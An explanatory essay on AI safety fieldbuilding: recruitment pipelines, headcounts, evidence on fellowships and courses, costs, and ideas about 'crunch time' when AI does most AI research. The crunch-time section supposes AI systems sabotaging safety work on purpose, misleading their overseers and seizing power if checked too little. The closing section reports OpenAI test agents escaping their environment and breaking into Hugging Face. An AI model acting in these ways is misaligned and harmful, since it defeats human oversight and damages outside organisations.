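# Risks in AI safety community building: recruitment, growth and what can go wrong

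## What is AI safety community building, and how large has the field become?

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether from systems that pursue goals their makers never intended or from people who use AI to build weapons. Community building is the part of that effort that recruits, trains, funds and connects people. Practitioners often call it fieldbuilding or capacity building. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide for people choosing a career, defines it as "developing talent and creating infrastructure for AI safety". The work can include writing a curriculum and teaching it over video, matching beginners with mentors, running a shared office for researchers from different organisations, or deciding which of these projects gets a grant.

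AI safety community builders try to bring more people into direct safety work, such as looking for signs of deception inside a language model or drafting government reporting rules for AI companies. The usual case for spending time this way, known as the multiplier argument, is that an hour spent bringing others into a field can yield more than an hour of direct work. A programme's gain is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which people in the field call its counterfactual effect.

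Public campaigning is different again, because it targets voters and governments and asks most of them to support the cause rather than make a career of it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that has historically preferred an "inside game", with its people working in AI companies, government offices and think tanks. Community building has mostly supplied people for those jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a recent campaign, Team Human, in which more than 60 well-known creators began in October 2026 to demand an international agreement to slow AI down.

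AI safety community building has no clear boundaries. A professor who does research all week may also train dozens of students, and 80,000 Hours counts podcasts and videos for large audiences as fieldbuilding, since many people first hear of AI safety there. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that the community also has no set procedure for joining, and that people belong to it because they share certain worries. That makes it hard to say how many people belong, and even harder to say whether someone at the edge of the community who does something terrible ever belonged.

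### From a first video to a job

Community builders call the steps from first contact to paid work a talent pipeline. Ruth, a hypothetical second-year computer science student, could go through it like this.

Ruth watches a video about AI risk, or reads *AI 2027*, a scenario of the next few years of AI development. She then joins the weekly discussions of her university's AI safety group. According to 80,000 Hours, groups like this can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, but they easily fall apart when a good organiser leaves. The organiser suggests an online course, in which Ruth reads set texts and discusses them with a facilitator and a few other students. In the spring, the group takes her on a weekend retreat, where she meets people who work in AI safety. One of them tells her which fellowships to try.

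A fellowship is a paid or supported training period of weeks or months, usually under a mentor, in which Ruth moves from learning about the field to producing work in it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes one that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 for people outside OpenAI. Fellows work on subjects such as safety evaluation and severe misuse, and each must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. OpenAI gives them a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentors from its own staff, but no access to its internal systems. Applicants need letters of reference but no particular degree. Most programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), so if Ruth misses a deadline she may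 wait many months for the next.

If the fellowship goes well, she applies for a job at a research non-profit, at a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or on a safety team inside an AI company. Few people take every step. An experienced security engineer might go straight from listening to a podcast to interviewing for a job. There are also programs for people who don't plan to do technical work. The Tarbell Fellowship places writers in newsrooms, and Horizon and IAPS run fellowships for people who want policy jobs.

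Six organisations run or pay for much of this.

- BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety and helps its students find work in the field. It dates from 2021 and has a staff of seven.
- MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of a podcast that MATS sponsors, put its alumni at 446 in January 2026.
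- Kairos trains and supports the students who run university groups, through its Pathfinder Fellowship.
- Constellation provides workspace in Berkeley, California, for people who work on AI safety, and the OpenAI fellows may use it.
- 80,000 Hours gives career advice through articles, a podcast, a job board and individual conversations.
- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work, including community building.

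### Where the recruits used to come from

Two older networks supplied most of the early recruits. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and around groups in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members were arguing about the dangers of superhuman AI when few academics took the subject seriously. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. In Frazier's account, it emerged at Oxford in the 2010s to bring that kind of reasoning to philanthropy, and later turned towards threats to humanity's long-term survival, including AI. EA gave AI safety much of its early money and staff. A student at the time might well have joined an EA group to talk about charity and global poverty and heard the case for worrying about AI there.

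ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and from about 2023 people no longer needed that detour. They now discover AI safety directly, through the news, a video or a course, and many have no tie to either older network. Safety papers are also less likely to have a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers accepted by the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had one. For 2026, with NeurIPS still to come, the figure is 150 of 954. Over the same years, safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the line between safety and ordinary work on reliability is fuzzy, so the trends are more trustworthy than the exact figures.

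### Counting heads

According to 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The later figure is based on counts by Stephen McAleese, who put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job's worth of work, so two half-time researchers count as one. His 2025 count was 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

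He searched for organisations, with some help from an AI research tool, then used their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to guess how many people at each worked on safety. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 others. They ranged in size from one-person outfits to the AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff.

A list of safety organisations leaves out people who do safety work elsewhere, such as a professor whose lab studies how language models go wrong but who never calls the work AI safety. The list also missed many Chinese groups. It counted 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, though someone at the center would have said about 18. Other entries look too high. The list counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, though perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work concerns the risks of very advanced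 AI, and it included one organisation twice. It also classed MATS and Constellation, with 38 people between them, as technical organisations, although they mainly train and host researchers.

The biggest gap is probably inside the AI companies. McAleese credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a total of 85 technical safety staff. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much higher figure in a column that also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* After the companies declined to give her numbers, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search public profiles. It identified 373 safety staff at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic objected that its share, 119, "materially understates" the true number. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three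 offered a better one. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, so some of the 373 would fall outside a count of people working on catastrophic risk.

BlueDot's figures are even harder to reconcile with McAleese's estimate. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people BlueDot has reached at over 7,000, and says that almost 1,000 of them hold an AI safety role full time. If the whole field were only 1,100 people, BlueDot, with its seven staff, would have taught almost all of them. Probably "AI safety role" is defined more loosely here, and the field is also a good deal bigger than McAleese's lists. It would not be very surprising if the true figure for 2025 were 50% higher than his, or even double.

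The field's growth rate is less certain than its size. McAleese fitted a curve to his technical data and got 21% a year, but he assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of staff. That assumption gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, so it overstates the early numbers and makes later growth look slow. His two totals, 400 and 1,100, imply growth of about 40% a year, though some of that comes from organisations he added to the list for the second count.

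By the spring of 2026 nobody had published a comparable headcount for the year. Growth of 20 to 40% would bring McAleese's count of 1,100 to roughly 1,300 to 1,500 by the autumn, but this is only an extrapolation. There is better evidence for the number of people in training. Kairos and Constellation expect about 2,000 people to go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only around 300 to go through fellowships for other kinds of work. Even allowing for people who do two fellowships in a row, there would be around three times as many research fellows in 2026 as technical staff McAleese counted in the entire field the year before.

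### Beside the industry

Far more people work at the companies that build AI than in AI safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, estimates that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, or about eight for every technical safety researcher on McAleese's list. Olson's four companies employ more than 11,000 people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a much broader group, the roughly 519,000 people in the United States who were designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems in March 2026. It also counts 331,445 such jobs posted by American employers in 2025. Most of those people do not work on the most powerful systems, so the 5,000 figure is the fairer comparison.

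It is less certain that the gap is widening. 80,000 Hours believes that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff. OpenAI's growth fits that view. It had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by 2025, while McAleese's total for the safety field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. But one company's headcount is a poor proxy for a whole industry's, and a safety researcher at Anthropic counts as part of both the industry and the safety field. The imbalance itself is not in dispute and is the simplest argument for recruiting more people, though it doesn't establish what they would do.

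### How growth can go wrong

80,000 Hours recommends community building as a career and does it for a living, and it still lists ways the work can backfire. Others in the field worry about wider damage. Put together, the main dangers are these:

- Recruits may speed up the technology they came to make safe. They may take their skills to capabilities work, meaning work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful, or draw investors' attention to what AI can do. People and ideas from AI safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
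- A bigger and more professional field may lose some of its honesty and care. Weak or misleading research can then give companies and the public a false sense of security.
- Activists may turn a question of risk into a partisan one, and a link in the public mind between AI safety and liberal politics may make agreement harder. Bad regulation could leave matters worse than none.
- Advisers may steer people away from something more useful, or put off the most capable, who tend to have high standards and good alternatives.
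- Newcomers may do important work badly, or alienate people who would otherwise have been allies.

80,000 Hours thinks bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones. It argues that most programmes simply get people to think harder about their careers, and that people tend to notice when advice does not suit them. It also doubts that many people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, though it admits that those who stay away are hard to survey. This is a reasonable defence of career advice, but it does little to answer the worries about the race between AI companies, about politics or about the field's own standards, because a person can choose a career freely and thoughtfully and still make any of those problems worse. It also does not address the graduate of three fellowships who then finds no job, or the very rare person who takes up the field's ideas and later commits fraud or violence.

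## How well do the programmes move people into AI safety work?

The multiplier argument compares two ways of spending the same few weeks. A researcher could spend them on research, or could spend them persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for the rest of her career. The friend's career would nearly double what the researcher achieves in a lifetime. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, calls this the naive version of the case. Bergal makes grants for community building at Coefficient Giving and agrees with the conclusion, but it follows only if four things are true:

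- The recruits are about as able as the recruiter.
- They would not have come anyway.
- They do useful work once they arrive.
- They do not merely take a job that the next applicant would have done just as well.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these. Suppose the organiser of Ruth's university group spends two years running it, and ten members later take AI safety jobs. Their work is on average 80% as valuable as the organiser's own would have been. One in five would not have entered the field without the group, and half of the jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. The organiser's gain, in careers, is

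10 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8

If each career lasts only five years, that gain is four years of work in return for the organiser's two. But if only one member in twenty needed the group, the gain drops to 0.2 of a career, or one year of work, and the organiser should have done research instead.

Participants' ability is probably the smallest concern, since people who came through these programmes now run safety organisations and lead research at AI companies. It is harder to judge how useful their work is, and nobody has a good measure of this, so evaluators count jobs and papers. One commenter on Bergal's essay thought most current research on making AI systems safe was useless, like most work in any field, and that newcomers do more good by helping others understand the stakes. Another guessed that half of those who start in the next year will never become as good at research as AI systems.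 Someone replied that people, even some university students, often go from first contact with the field to useful work in under a year.

### What people say brought them in

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people what had shaped their careers. All of them worked on reducing global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, and they ranged from promising people early in their careers to staff of AI companies and safety organisations. One open-ended question asked for their top four influences, so answers could include people, such as a partner, as well as programmes. According to Bergal, 60% listed something her team was funding. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA conferences (12%).

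Bergal concedes most of the obvious objections to the survey. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through community-building organisations. Respondents were describing their own motives, and they knew that a funder of these programmes was asking. The answers also mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when many more recruits came through effective altruism. Only six people named MATS, and five named BlueDot Impact's online course. The survey is therefore decent evidence that university groups used to matter, but it provides little evidence about the courses and fellowships that are now among her team's biggest grantees.

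Nearly everyone in the sample had already entered the field or was on the way in, a further problem that she does not discuss. The survey would miss a student who went to a university group for a year and then chose another career, so it can't show how often the groups succeed. A respondent who named an influence might also have entered the field without it. Julian Hazell (2025), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that the returns on such programmes surprised him when he examined the numbers. A grant and a fellowship helped him get started, but he told Bergal that he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, only much more slowly.

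Other people also credit several influences. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, came close to taking a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He counts a call with 80,000 Hours among the things that moved him towards AI safety, but he had come across LessWrong as a teenager and already knew some of the researchers his adviser put him in touch with. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, thinks Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", but he also credits early friends, a personal grant, encouragement from people in the Bay Area and the donors who gave the starting capital. If each of these programmes and funders counts Apollo as its own success, their combined totals will count it several times.

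### A thousand careers and an assumed 10%

80,000 Hours estimates the multiplier from the nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni now in full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of those people just 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. 80,000 Hours says a full calculation would also have to include alumni who take jobs later, alumni who leave the field, and the work of the course facilitators, who are not on the staff, but it still thinks 100 is a reasonable approximation.

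The 10% is an assumption, meant to be cautious. The table below repeats the calculation with other values, rounding the number of people in roles up to 1,000. It also allows for displacement, the part of a recruit's work that the next applicant would have done anyway.

| Assumed effect of the course on each person | Careers gained, no displacement | Half the value displaced | 80% displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
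| 1% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 30% | 300 | 150 | 60 |

The top right-hand and bottom left-hand figures are based on the same 1,000 roles, but the first would be a poor return on the work of BlueDot's seven staff, while the second would make BlueDot one of the best things anyone has done for the field.

There is a partial check on the 10%. In BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, published in 2024, the organisation followed up the 342 people to whom it had offered places on that year's course. It compared their application forms with their online profiles about two years later, and surveyed them in January 2024. Eighteen had been working on AI safety at the start, and 123 were doing so roughly full time by the follow-up. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plans, and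 BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. (In its conclusion, "most of the 20" becomes all 20.)

Twenty out of 123 is 16%, so 10% looks reasonable. But ChatGPT came out between the application and the follow-up, and some of those 20 people might have changed their plans because of that. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the 85 who already wanted to work on AI safety might have given up without the course. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, so it could easily have learned more by looking up the later careers of the 108 applicants who didn't get offers in the same way.

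BlueDot Impact's more recent claims are harder to use. It now advertises more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. 80,000 Hours' figures show about 14% of the people BlueDot has reached in AI safety roles, and over a third of its 2022 participants. These percentages probably describe different groups and kinds of job.

### Would someone else have done the job?

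Suppose Ruth finishes her fellowship and a safety organisation hires her. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that the field has grown only if Ruth would not have got into AI safety work without the fellowship and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Otherwise the fellowship has "moved a person around rather than adding one". Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programmes. She found many attempts to establish whether participants would have entered the field anyway, nearly all of which relied on asking participants, but almost none to establish whether employers would have found someone equally good. The nearest came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements where the organisation hadn't otherwise been considering the person it hired.

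80,000 Hours thinks displacement is often small. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a few have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. The runner-up may be much weaker, and some senior posts go unfilled. Ability in the field is also heavy-tailed, with a few people accounting for much of what gets done, so one more very strong candidate can matter a lot.

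Interviews that MATS held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders suggest that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, so they hire very selectively and turn promising candidates away. If the supply of supervisors limits the number of junior posts, training another good junior researcher will mostly lead to another good candidate being rejected. With so many research fellows in training in 2026, displacement is probably high for junior research jobs. It should be much lower for senior people, and for the managers and other non-research staff whom the field struggles to find.

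When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited the programme with increasing their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to the field whoever gets the job, whereas a better CV or reference may only help one good candidate beat another. It can still save an employer weeks of sifting through applications.

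Displacement reduces the value of each recruit, but it also reduces what people give up by recruiting instead of doing research. If a junior research post would have gone to someone equally good, a person who turns it down to run a student group gives up very little impact. This is a reason for people who could do either job to consider community building. People who found organisations are the exception. Apollo created jobs that did not exist before, and a fellowship that produces one such founder per year may do more good through that person than through all its other placements.

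### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

No AI safety course or fellowship appears to have published a controlled study of its effect on careers. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR (a remote mentoring programme that Kairos runs) and ARENA (a technical bootcamp). She used AI to find their claims and checked every figure herself. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. The closest she found to a controlled study in the wider movement was a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared people who attended EA conferences with people who did not.

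She also noticed that the highest figures tend to appear in recruitment posts and donation appeals. LASR Labs, a London research programme, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has published no impact report. MATS and ARENA do publish impact reports, which give lower figures and some discussion of their limits.

Even the better reports leave a lot uncertain. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and 72 responded, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% were working or interning on making AI systems safe, 29% were doing such research independently, and one person was working on capabilities. That puts 78% of respondents in safety, but the share of all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if no non-respondents were in the field, to about 90%, if all of them were. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% in the same survey said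 they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field, so the results may reflect how well MATS picks fellows rather than how much it changes them.

Kairos, which runs SPAR and a programme for student organisers, identified around 80 participants who went on to full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. It believes its programmes were the main route into AI safety work for a very large fraction of them, though it describes the exercise as a "shallow retrospective". Kairos has since raised $50 million, and SPAR expects to accept well over 500 people in its next round. Following up with both accepted and rejected applicants from that round after 18 months would be far more informative than the 80 success stories.

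Thomas-Walters proposes something close to that, using old records. Most programmes score their applicants and reject far more than they accept. People just above and just below the line should be about equally promising, so any later difference between them is probably due to the programme. MATS already has a suitable comparison group, because in 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. An evaluator could check public profiles 18 months after the decision and count how many in each group work full time on AI safety. If 70% of the fellows and 60% of the waiting-list group did, that would suggest the fellowship raised the share by about ten percentage points.

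Such a study would have its own problems:

- The numbers are small. With 120 people in one group and 63 in the other, an evaluator could reliably detect only a difference of 20 percentage points or more. Pooling four similar cohorts would bring that down to about 11.
- Near misses do not give up. About 26% of MATS's roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Others will join a rival fellowship, so the comparison would show what MATS adds to a world full of similar programmes, and could find little even if the programmes as a whole do a lot.
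- The line may be in the wrong place. A commenter with experience at ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, said that the best three of 15 participants often matter more than the other 12 combined, and nobody like them is among the near misses. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the likeliest to succeed without help.

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, gave the fullest reply to the audit. He said MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers sooner and does not claim to be the only reason employers hire them. In an earlier alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. He added that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed but unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. When another commenter suggested choosing among the best applicants by lottery, Kidd objected that the field has only a few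 years, that mentors volunteer their time and want the best fellows, and that results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

Those are fair objections to a lottery, but they hardly apply to a search through old application records, which would not change who gets a place or take up mentors' time. The unpublished investigations may be good, but outsiders cannot tell, and the investigator is also the funder. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort. If one of the larger programmes did the same, the results would be more informative than another round of alumni surveys.

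Until then, any estimate is mostly judgement. A 10% effect seems about right for a broad online course. It could easily be higher for university groups, which reach students before they have chosen a career. It could be lower for MATS if the outcome measured is just having a job in the field.

### What a career change costs

BlueDot Impact's 2022 course cost about £440 for each of its 342 students, or around £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers to the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whom BlueDot credits to the course. If only half of those 20 needed the course, it cost about £15,000 for each person who did. All three figures look low for moving someone into a career in the field, though other programmes probably spent money on the same people afterwards.

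Fellowships cost much more per person. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* estimated that $100,000 is about four to five times the cost of one more place at MATS, which implies $20,000 to $25,000 per place. If one fellow in five would not otherwise have entered the field, that comes to $100,000 to $125,000 per additional person entering the field. Both the cost estimate and the one-in-five figure are shaky. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to fellows who would have entered the field anyway but arrive sooner or better trained, which Kidd says is the main purpose of MATS.

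A top-down calculation gives a higher cost per person. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. On McAleese's count, growth of 20 to 40% would add 220 to 440 people to the field each year. Even if the grants were responsible for all of them, each additional person would cost roughly $340,000 to $680,000. This overstates the cost, because McAleese probably missed many people and because some of the money goes to other catastrophic risks or to videos and events whose effects take years to appear. The price could still be good for a career spent on the right problem. But it is far more than £7,500, and cheap courses with good stories should not be treated as representative of the whole portfolio.

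### Is the work still neglected?

With that much money available, community building is no longer short of funds in any ordinary sense. Bergal's team of 11 makes up a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking staff for AI. She argues that too few talented people want to do the work. 80,000 Hours agrees and says leaders across the field told it the same. One of its examples is the think tank IAPS, which received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it.

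Bergal goes further and thinks that many of the people who only just qualify for jobs at larger safety organisations, such as Apollo, the evaluation group METR and Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help to start a community-building organisation, and would do more good that way. In 2021, when she worked on grants for both community building and technical research, she thought the community-building team had several times the impact of the team funding technical research, perhaps ten times. She believes the gap has narrowed since, because there are now better technical projects to fund.

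She says she has no rigorous way to compare the two and is sharing her intuitions. The people she quotes in support mostly work at Coefficient Giving or Redwood Research, a safety research group, so they are well informed but not very independent. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood and likes much of what her team funds, said he did not know how many of those new hires were able to do what she describes, but that any who were should strongly consider it.

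The shortage of people may soon get worse. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that a stock market listing by Anthropic will lead to a surge of donations to AI safety. Good organisers would then be even scarcer relative to money, which strengthens Bergal's case for becoming one. The extra money would also make it easier for programmes to expand without finding out whether they work.

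## What could a larger, better-connected expert community do in crunch time?

Part of the case for recruiting now depends on "crunch time", a period that may last only a year. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving and now works at METR, described it in an 80,000 Hours interview published in February 2026. In her usage, it begins when AI systems do all or nearly all of the research that goes into building better AI systems. Progress that people expected to take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. Earlier writers used the phrase more loosely, for the last few years before human-level AI.

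AI systems might not be very dangerous when crunch time starts, but Cotra worries that they could go from useful to uncontrollable within about 12 months. During those months the leading companies would have a huge supply of AI labour, and by default they would use nearly all of it to make AI more powerful. She wants to redirect as much of it as possible to protective work, such as making AI systems honest and steerable, fixing software flaws before attackers find them, detecting new pathogens and helping governments negotiate.

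This is compatible with slowing down. Cotra describes a scale of how much AI labour goes into making AI more powerful, from almost all of it in a race to none in a pause. She would much rather the transition took 10 or 20 years than one, and she thinks a large part of the reason for the extra time would be to do protective work.

The plan would fail if AI systems became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, because nobody would have time to redirect their work. It could also fail if they were brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else, or if they had aims of their own and did the protective work badly on purpose. Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that the companies won't do much of this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they will use AI to help make AI safe, but her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that none has committed a stated fraction of its AI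 labour to it. Cotra imagines a company whose AI labour is equivalent to 100,000 very able people and which puts the equivalent of 100 on safety. That 0.1% might still exceed the company's human safety staff, so the company could truthfully announce a big increase.

Wiblin suggested the companies could sign a contract to use, say, half their computing power for safety. Cotra replied that this would probably raise antitrust problems. A government could impose the same rule, but inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research and go from team to team asking what each was working on. She thinks that would take regulators with far more technical expertise than governments have now.

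### Who would check the AI's work?

Somebody has to decide what the redirected AI systems should work on and judge whether their results are good. AI systems learn fastest on tasks where success is quickly visible, such as writing a program that either runs or crashes. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI systems help her friends who do machine learning research far more than they help her with strategy and grant decisions. A convincing but wrong safety result would be hard to catch, especially if the system that produced it had an incentive to mislead.

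A larger community might help by reducing the number of AI workers each person has to oversee. In a hypothetical company with 100,000 AI workers, half of them working on safety, 100 human overseers would each be responsible for 500 safety workers, while 1,000 would each be responsible for 50. Checking everything slows the work down, but checking too little gives the systems a chance to take power. More people with good judgement would ease that trade-off, though 50 tireless workers may still be too many for one person.

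AI could replace the overseers too. More than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money pays people's salaries. Cotra thinks AI systems might do better work than most of those people within a few years, and that most of the money should then buy computing power instead. Someone who spends five years learning to run experiments will not have added much if an AI system can then run them better. Judgement about which results to trust will probably stay useful for longer, but few junior recruits have it.

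Experts outside the companies might not get access to the AI labour. A company with a big lead could keep its best systems to itself, or charge more than a foundation can pay. Cotra bets that the leading companies will still be close together when crunch time starts, and that competition will force them to keep selling. She is much less sure that this will hold later. She suggests that funders hold investments that gain value when computing gets expensive, or even buy chips and rent them out until the funders need them. That would help if prices rise, but not if the company refuses to sell.

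### Getting a warning heard

People also have to notice that crunch time has begun, and then convince others. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are not much use for this because AI systems soon reach the top scores. Cotra would rather know how fast AI companies are making discoveries, and what share of their code changes AI systems both write and review. The companies have good commercial reasons to keep this private, because fast discovery attracts imitators and slow discovery worries investors.

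The AI safety community in the Bay Area already hears some of it through friends at the companies. Cotra thinks these ties have helped people see what was coming, but officials in Washington, London or Brussels can't take action that requires sacrifices on the basis of a rumour from a San Francisco party. She also doubts that a government office of 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence quickly enough and then get anyone to listen. She envisions something more like the public alarm over COVID, with many technical experts looking at the same figures and giving their opinions. It would help a lot if a well-known sceptic looked at the data and changed his mind. The community might help bring that about through contact with outsiders, but not by recruiting more people who already agree.

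Even apparent agreement can be shallow. Cotra once sat on a conference panel where about seven out of ten people expected AI to be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, but eight out of ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about the tension, they quickly backed away from the definition they had just accepted. If an expert announced that human-level AI had arrived, these people might well agree but do nothing about it.

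### People at short notice

Governments and evaluators may need experts within days. Cotra had to take on unfamiliar work at short notice in 2022, when the FTX Foundation collapsed and hundreds of people lost grants or feared they would. Her employer put out an emergency call for applications. She had worked there for more than six years, mostly on research, and had never made a grant, but she made about 50 in roughly six weeks.

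That is encouraging for anyone who wants a reserve of people who know the field and can switch jobs in an emergency. But she also couldn't look into any of the grants very deeply. When she later hired people to help with a different grant programme, she thought she might have got through the work faster alone. New staff take up experienced people's time, and in crunch time experienced people would have very little to spare. If a government took six months to hire someone, half of a 12-month crunch time would be gone before the person's first day.

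A reserve only helps if most of the preparation happens beforehand. Officials could agree contracts and vet people now, and evaluators could practise together on smaller incidents. Cotra would also like governments to remove the rules that make it harder for them than for industry to use AI. Otherwise, she says, the companies will have fast cars and the regulators horses and buggies. Funders need to prepare as well. At Coefficient Giving, a junior grantmaker usually finds an opportunity and has to convince a manager, who convinces someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. Nobody would want a billion-dollar decision to start that way, but Cotra did not know what the alternative would look like.

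### Pressure from inside, trust between rivals

Employees of AI companies would probably be the first to know that crunch time had started. They could ask their managers to move computing power to safety, refuse to work on something, or tell the public. California's SB 53, a law on AI transparency, includes whistleblower protections, which matter because a company might keep its most important progress secret.

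One objection is divided loyalty. An employee with friends, a salary and shares at stake may find reasons to wait, and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 showed that staff can side with the person running the company. A researcher's threat to resign will also carry less weight once AI systems do most of the research, because the company can then manage without her. Employees who want firm commitments from their employers would be wise to ask before crunch time, while they are still hard to replace.

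Better-connected experts might also help rival companies and governments trust one another. If Anthropic offered to slow down provided OpenAI did too, someone at OpenAI who had worked with Anthropic's staff for years could judge whether the offer was serious. AI systems might draft a good agreement between the United States and China, but Cotra expects people from both countries would still have to meet, discuss it and feel comfortable with the result. She thinks an idea like that takes years to become familiar enough for leaders to turn to it in an emergency.

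Personal trust is useful for starting talks and clearing up misunderstandings, but somebody also has to be able to check what is running in the other side's data centres. A company that falls behind could lose its investors and its best staff, so it is tempted to cheat, and its executives know that their counterparts face the same temptation.

### Why size and connection differ

A field can become less well connected as it grows, because the number of possible pairs of people grows faster than the number of people. By McAleese's two counts, the AI safety field had 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of possible pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* people, therefore grew more than sevenfold, from 79,800 to 604,450.

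Suppose each person knows 40 others in the field. This figure is invented, but most people can't keep up with many more colleagues than that. Each person would have known about 10% of the field in 2022 and under 4% in 2025. To get back to 10%, everyone would have to know 110 others.

Introductions also get harder. If people formed these acquaintances at random, two strangers would have someone in common about 99% of the time in the field of 400, but about 77% of the time in the field of 1,100. In practice, people mostly know others in their own office or city. A researcher in Berkeley may know a dozen people who could introduce her to another researcher there, but nobody who could introduce her to the official in Beijing or London she needs to reach that afternoon.

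This matters when choosing what to fund. A retreat where 60 people each make five lasting contacts creates 150 new ties, compared with the 22,000 that the invented figure implies for the whole field. Those 150 ties would make little difference if everyone there were a Bay Area researcher, but if half were government evaluators from other countries, they could be most of the links between the two groups. Another online course for beginners might add more people to the field but no links between those groups.

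### Three people at OpenAI

Events in the summer of 2026 tested several of these ideas, although it was not crunch time in Cotra's sense because AI systems had not taken over nearly all AI research. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face's own staff detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its tests. The AI safety community had no visible part in raising this first alarm.

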